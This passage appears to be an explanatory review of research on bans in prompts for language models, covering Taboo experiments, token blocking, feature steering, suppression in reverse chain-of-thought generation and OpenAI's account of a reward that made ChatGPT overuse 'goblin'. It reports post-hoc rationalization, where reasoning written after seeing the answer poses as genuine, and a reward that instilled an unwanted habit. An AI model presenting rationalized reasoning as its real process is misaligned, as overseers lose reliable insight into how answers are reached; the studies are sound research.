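Here e is a list of numbers representing what the program does and how it is built, and G is the set of four-character sequences in its text. Identical programs score 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, averaged 0.63. But two programs written without any ban would also differ, so only the difference beyond that amount could come from the ban. The score also measures overall difference, so a program could score high while still having the banned feature.

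Letting models reason before answering improved their results on these problems but made almost no difference on a companion set that required combining techniques from different fields. This suggests that reasoning helps particularly when a model has to work around a restriction.

### Stories, poems and product ideas

*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applied denial prompting to other kinds of writing. After a model wrote a piece, GPT-4o listed the main concepts in it, and the researchers barred the model from reusing them. Across 250 tasks of each kind, the ban made short stories and poems more novel but made ideas for using tools creatively less novel. Just asking for novelty had the same pattern of effects.

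The request for novelty is a useful comparison because it doesn't name any concepts. If naming forbidden concepts made models keep using them, the ban should do clearly worse than the request, at least on stories and poems. But the study scored novelty, and a text can become more novel overall while still reusing a banned concept. Both methods also tended to lower quality as they increased originality.

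Models can also generate the examples they have to avoid. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, using 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures. One approach had the model list ideas, sort them into categories and then think of ideas outside those categories. The researchers measured novelty as distance in meaning from the ideas that two ordinary prompts produced. Two of the four prompts based on leaving familiar categories were among the best, ahead of most prompts modelled on formal creativity methods.

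The instruction to leave the categories may not explain why the best prompts did well, because those prompts also used words such as "wild" and "unconventional". Carichon and colleagues suspect that these words account for much of the effect. Their scoring could also favour prompts that produce two lists. When an answer contained several lists, they kept only the last one, which would discard the obvious ideas a model had written first but keep those in an ordinary prompt's single list. A fairer control would ask for a second list without forbidding anything from the first.

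A model's early ideas may influence its later ones even if nobody supplies an example. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this happens because each token depends on the text so far. If the first few product ideas combine a sensor with feedback, many of the later ones may too. A ban on repeating those ideas would leave them in the context, whereas starting a new conversation would remove them.

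Models can also repeat an idea that the prompt never mentioned, because it is typical of their output. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), someone asked ChatGPT for a cosy, soft design on the theme of clouds and kept getting sleek, minimalist technology offices. Nobody had shown it such an office, so tests of whether models copy an example also need a baseline prompt that doesn't mention the example.

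The results described here don't compare the same example shown with and without a ban, which is the comparison that matters most. Researchers could easily run it by giving a model the brief for the spill-proof cup, with or without the sample and with or without the ban. They could collect several hundred designs for each version and have judges count the straws without knowing which version produced each design.

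### Enforcing a ban in the game of Taboo

In Taboo, the forbidden words are ones a speaker would naturally use, so many of them have high semantic pressure. *Don't Say It!*, by Candussio and colleagues, used 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Each model could use up to 30 words to describe the word on the card, and words with the same root as a forbidden word were also banned. The researchers compared an ordinary ban with methods that act on the model directly.

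One such method blocks tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The researchers either blocked every possible first token of a forbidden word before the model started writing, or checked each word after the model finished it. If a word was forbidden, the software went back to where the word began and blocked the token the model had chosen there.

Another method alters the model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, averaged the directions of these features, and changed the activity at every step:

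h′ = h + α |h| d

h is the activity at one layer, d is the average direction, and α sets how far and which way to push. In this case, the push is away from the forbidden concepts. The prompts for this method didn't name the forbidden words.

| Share of descriptions that followed the rules | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
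| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens blocked from the start | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Words blocked as they appeared | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Internal features altered | 55.7% | – | – |

Gemma used a forbidden word exactly as it appeared on the card in 52.1% of its descriptions when it was not given the list and in 2.6% when it was. No control condition mentioned the words without forbidding them, so the effect of the prohibition itself could be larger or smaller than this difference.

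The results for GPT-OSS resemble only half of Wegner's prediction. The ban worked better when the model could reason first, but it didn't backfire when the model had to answer at once.

Reasoning may not fully explain the 97.4%. The researchers used a repetition penalty only when the model reasoned, to stop it from getting stuck in loops. This penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, in some software including those in the prompt, which contained the forbidden words.

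People also broke the rules more often when they had no time to prepare. Eight volunteers described words from other cards, following the rules in 97.5% of 40 written descriptions they had time to think about and 82.1% of 39 spontaneous, spoken-style ones. In most of the spontaneous failures, they used a word related to a forbidden word, not the forbidden word itself. These results can't show whether the ban backfired, because nobody described the words without one.

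Blocking almost eliminated forbidden words, but some models then gave away the word they were describing. GPT-OSS without reasoning did this in 17.5% of descriptions when the software blocked tokens, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. The prompts didn't tell models to avoid the word they were describing, so adding that rule might fix much of the problem. Blocking from the start can also remove harmless words. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are common Italian words, the software blocked 2,171 tokens.

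Altering the features avoided mentioning the forbidden words, but it was much less effective than naming them in a ban. Even its gain over no ban may be exaggerated, because some descriptions switched to another language, and a description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word whether or not the model is avoiding the concept. In a sample of 29 descriptions that volunteers read, about 45% had switched, compared with about 6% when the software blocked words.

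### Whether anyone could guess the word

A description can follow every rule and still be useless. For example, Gemma described semolina in one case as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. The volunteers guessed the right word from 23% of the descriptions written with a list of forbidden words, 31% of those written with altered features and 38% of those written with blocking.

These percentages correspond to 15 of 64, 9 of 29 and 24 of 63 descriptions. If each guess is independent, a gap this large between listing and blocking could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Descriptions also broke the rules by giving away the word more often with blocking, which may explain some of its advantage.

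The researchers also had models guess the word from each description, and checked whether its first token was among the guesser's ten most likely next tokens. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, it was for 24.7% of those written without a ban, 11.3% with the list and about 17% with blocking. Descriptions written without a ban should be easier to guess from, because they can use the most helpful words. But blocking kept those words out at least as well as the list did, and its descriptions were still easier to guess from, so the list may have made Gemma more cautious than necessary. For GPT-OSS without reasoning, the list didn't make descriptions harder to guess from (18.6% with it and 17.5% without a ban).

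The model guessers are a poor substitute for people. Volunteers guessed 95% of the words that other volunteers had described spontaneously, but the right word was among the models' top ten guesses for only 5% of those descriptions, so a method that scores better when models guess could easily score worse when people do.

### Hiding an answer while reasoning towards it

Developers often have good answers to train a model on but no record of the reasoning behind them. They can give another model a question and its answer and have it write the missing steps. The other model may work backwards to justify the answer, and a student model trained on those steps would learn to reason as if the answer were already given.

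In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ban prevents this. A neutral prompt gave the model the question and answer and asked for an explanation. A suppression prompt also told it not to state or hint at the answer. A stronger version added that a leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". The model saw the answer in every case, so the neutral prompt serves as a mention-only control, which most studies of bans on models lack.

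The researchers measured the answer's influence in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question and giving rare words more weight. Trajectory anchoring is how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the reasoning:

average over t of [H(rₜ | Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

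Q is the question, A is the answer, rₜ is the next token of the reasoning and H is entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain what comes next and rises as more tokens become plausible. To save computing time, the researchers calculated this at five points in each text. Probabilistic anchoring works in the opposite direction and measures how much the reasoning, R, helps a model predict the answer:

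[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A score of 0 means the reasoning doesn't help, and 1 means it makes the answer certain.

As an alternative to the ban, the researchers had the model write a plan first. Each line of the plan had a label, such as "retrieve", "infer" or "evaluate", and named an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then wrote the full reasoning from the plan while it could still see the answer.

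The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after the researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 100. The last column repeats the trajectory measure for the larger Qwen3-8B.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Trajectory, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
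| Plan | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

Suppression slightly reduced lexical and probabilistic anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring. The plan reduced all three. Peng and colleagues also had a much larger model write the different kinds of reasoning, and trained student models on them. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on a test of difficult single requests (ArenaHard), a test of long conversations (MultiChallenge) and a mathematics competition (AIME 2025).

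| Reasoning used for training | Single requests | Long conversations | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Plan | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Plan, from a teacher trained to write plans | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Suppression slightly improved performance on single requests but lowered it in long conversations for nearly every student model tested. The plan did better on every test in the table but didn't fully solve the problem. Qwen3-8B had scored 70.0 in mathematics before any of this training.

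### Whether this was an ironic process

Peng and colleagues use Wegner's theory to explain the rise in trajectory anchoring. They argue that a model told not to reveal an answer has to check each token against it, which strengthens the answer's influence on what the model writes. The rise is an ironic effect relative to a neutral prompt, but it could occur without such checking.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" If the reasoning begins by saying that the answer is Canberra, a model that reads it without having been shown the answer soon finds the answer there, so showing it beforehand adds little. If the reasoning instead discusses the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne without naming Canberra, knowing the answer remains helpful for longer. Trajectory anchoring would then rise because the model that wrote the reasoning had obeyed the instruction to keep the answer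 hidden.

Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. The next table shows trajectory anchoring before rescaling and how much the complete reasoning reveals about the answer. It includes two further variants, QA-SUP and PG-SUP.

| Prompt | Trajectory anchoring | Information about the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger suppression | 34.7 | 0.133 |
| Suppression | 34.7 | 0.135 |
| Neutral | 31.5 | 0.141 |
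| QA-SUP | 30.4 | 0.193 |
| PG-SUP | 29.9 | 0.216 |
| Plan | 22.8 | 0.111 |

In the first five rows, seeing the answer makes less difference when the reasoning reveals more. The plan is an exception. It reveals the least but also has the lowest trajectory anchoring, so something else must explain its advantage. The main suppression prompts reveal only slightly less than the neutral one, and that difference may be too small to explain the whole rise.

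The evidence for the rise is fairly weak. On Qwen3-8B it was about one point on the 100-point scale. The researchers also classified reasoning as genuine if it scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. Suppression lowered the share of genuine reasoning from 38.0% to about 36% on the smaller model, but raised it from 37.6% to almost 39% on the larger one. Two other models rated how far the reasoning seemed to depend on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rated suppression slightly worse than the neutral prompt, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly better.

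An earlier version of the study used a different measure instead of trajectory anchoring. That measure also seemed to show an ironic increase, but the increase was no longer reliable once the researchers used a better baseline. They dropped the measure, partly because it was sensitive to text length. They deserve credit for reporting this openly, but the change in results shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

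The prompts also differ in ways other than the ban. The neutral prompt asks for reasoning "from the question to your solutions" and for logical connections, and the suppression prompts leave out those phrases. This probably doesn't explain the rise, since asking for a connection to the solution should increase the answer's influence under the neutral prompt.

Peng and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and suggest tests for it, which they left for later work. If they are right, a model told to hide an answer should pay more attention to that answer as it writes, and its internal activity should contain more information about it. In the Anthropic experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, a forbidden word was about as active inside the model as one that the prompt merely mentioned, which doesn't support the idea that a ban adds activity. So far, the data show that telling a model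 to hide an answer doesn't stop the answer from guiding it, but an ironic process isn't needed to explain this.

### Asking for something else

The plan prompt was much longer than the others and gave detailed advice about how to reason, so its success doesn't necessarily show that models do better when told what to do than when told what to avoid. Writing the plan before the reasoning seems to matter. When the researchers had the model mix the two, the student's score on single requests fell from 59.5 to 52.2.

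*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested how well models follow rules for writing code. Models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual practice, but their compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it. The study concludes that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress something it was about to do.

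This finding reflects the models' habits more than the wording of the rules. A model can easily follow a rule to use something it would have used anyway, and people usually ban things a model would otherwise do. To separate the effect of wording from that of habit, researchers would have to ask for the same result both as a ban and as a positive instruction, for instance by telling some models not to put styling inside a web page's components and telling others to put it in a separate file. The study suggests replacing a ban with explicit steps towards the alternative, but did not test this.

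Asking for a specific alternative has a drawback when the user doesn't care which one the model chooses. A client who asks for a spout instead of banning straws will probably get fewer straws, but also fewer lids, valves and unexpected ideas. If the aim is variety, a ban should be compared with a general request for unusual ideas. Both raised novelty in the study of stories and poems.

### Training a habit away

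Developers can also train a model to follow bans more reliably. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* did this in 2024 for instructions to avoid one subject and discuss another instead. The researchers collected answers, criticisms of them and revised versions, then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer the revisions. The trained model did significantly better than the standard chat version of Llama 2 and than a model that relied on prompting alone, and it matched GPT-4 on the researchers' test. The instruction always offered a substitute subject, so the result doesn't show how well the same training would work for a ban without one.

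GPT-4 is long out of date, and recent models follow many simple word bans without special training. Later work, such as that of Yoon and colleagues, focuses more on why a model favours the unwanted answer.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to a training reward for a playful style. The company reported that "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. In 76.2% of the training datasets it checked, the reward scored answers with these words above other answers to the same problem. Some of the model's own answers then went into later training, which reinforced the habit. The company saw similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

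OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. It also withdrew the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, after which goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added the ban to Codex. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

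According to OpenAI, the model had a habit of talking about goblins before it was told not to. The ban was a stopgap for a model whose training the company could no longer change. Despite that headline, OpenAI's account doesn't describe the habit continuing after the ban. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Anyone with access to that version could run the same requests with and without the ban to see how much it reduces the habit in ordinary coding work.
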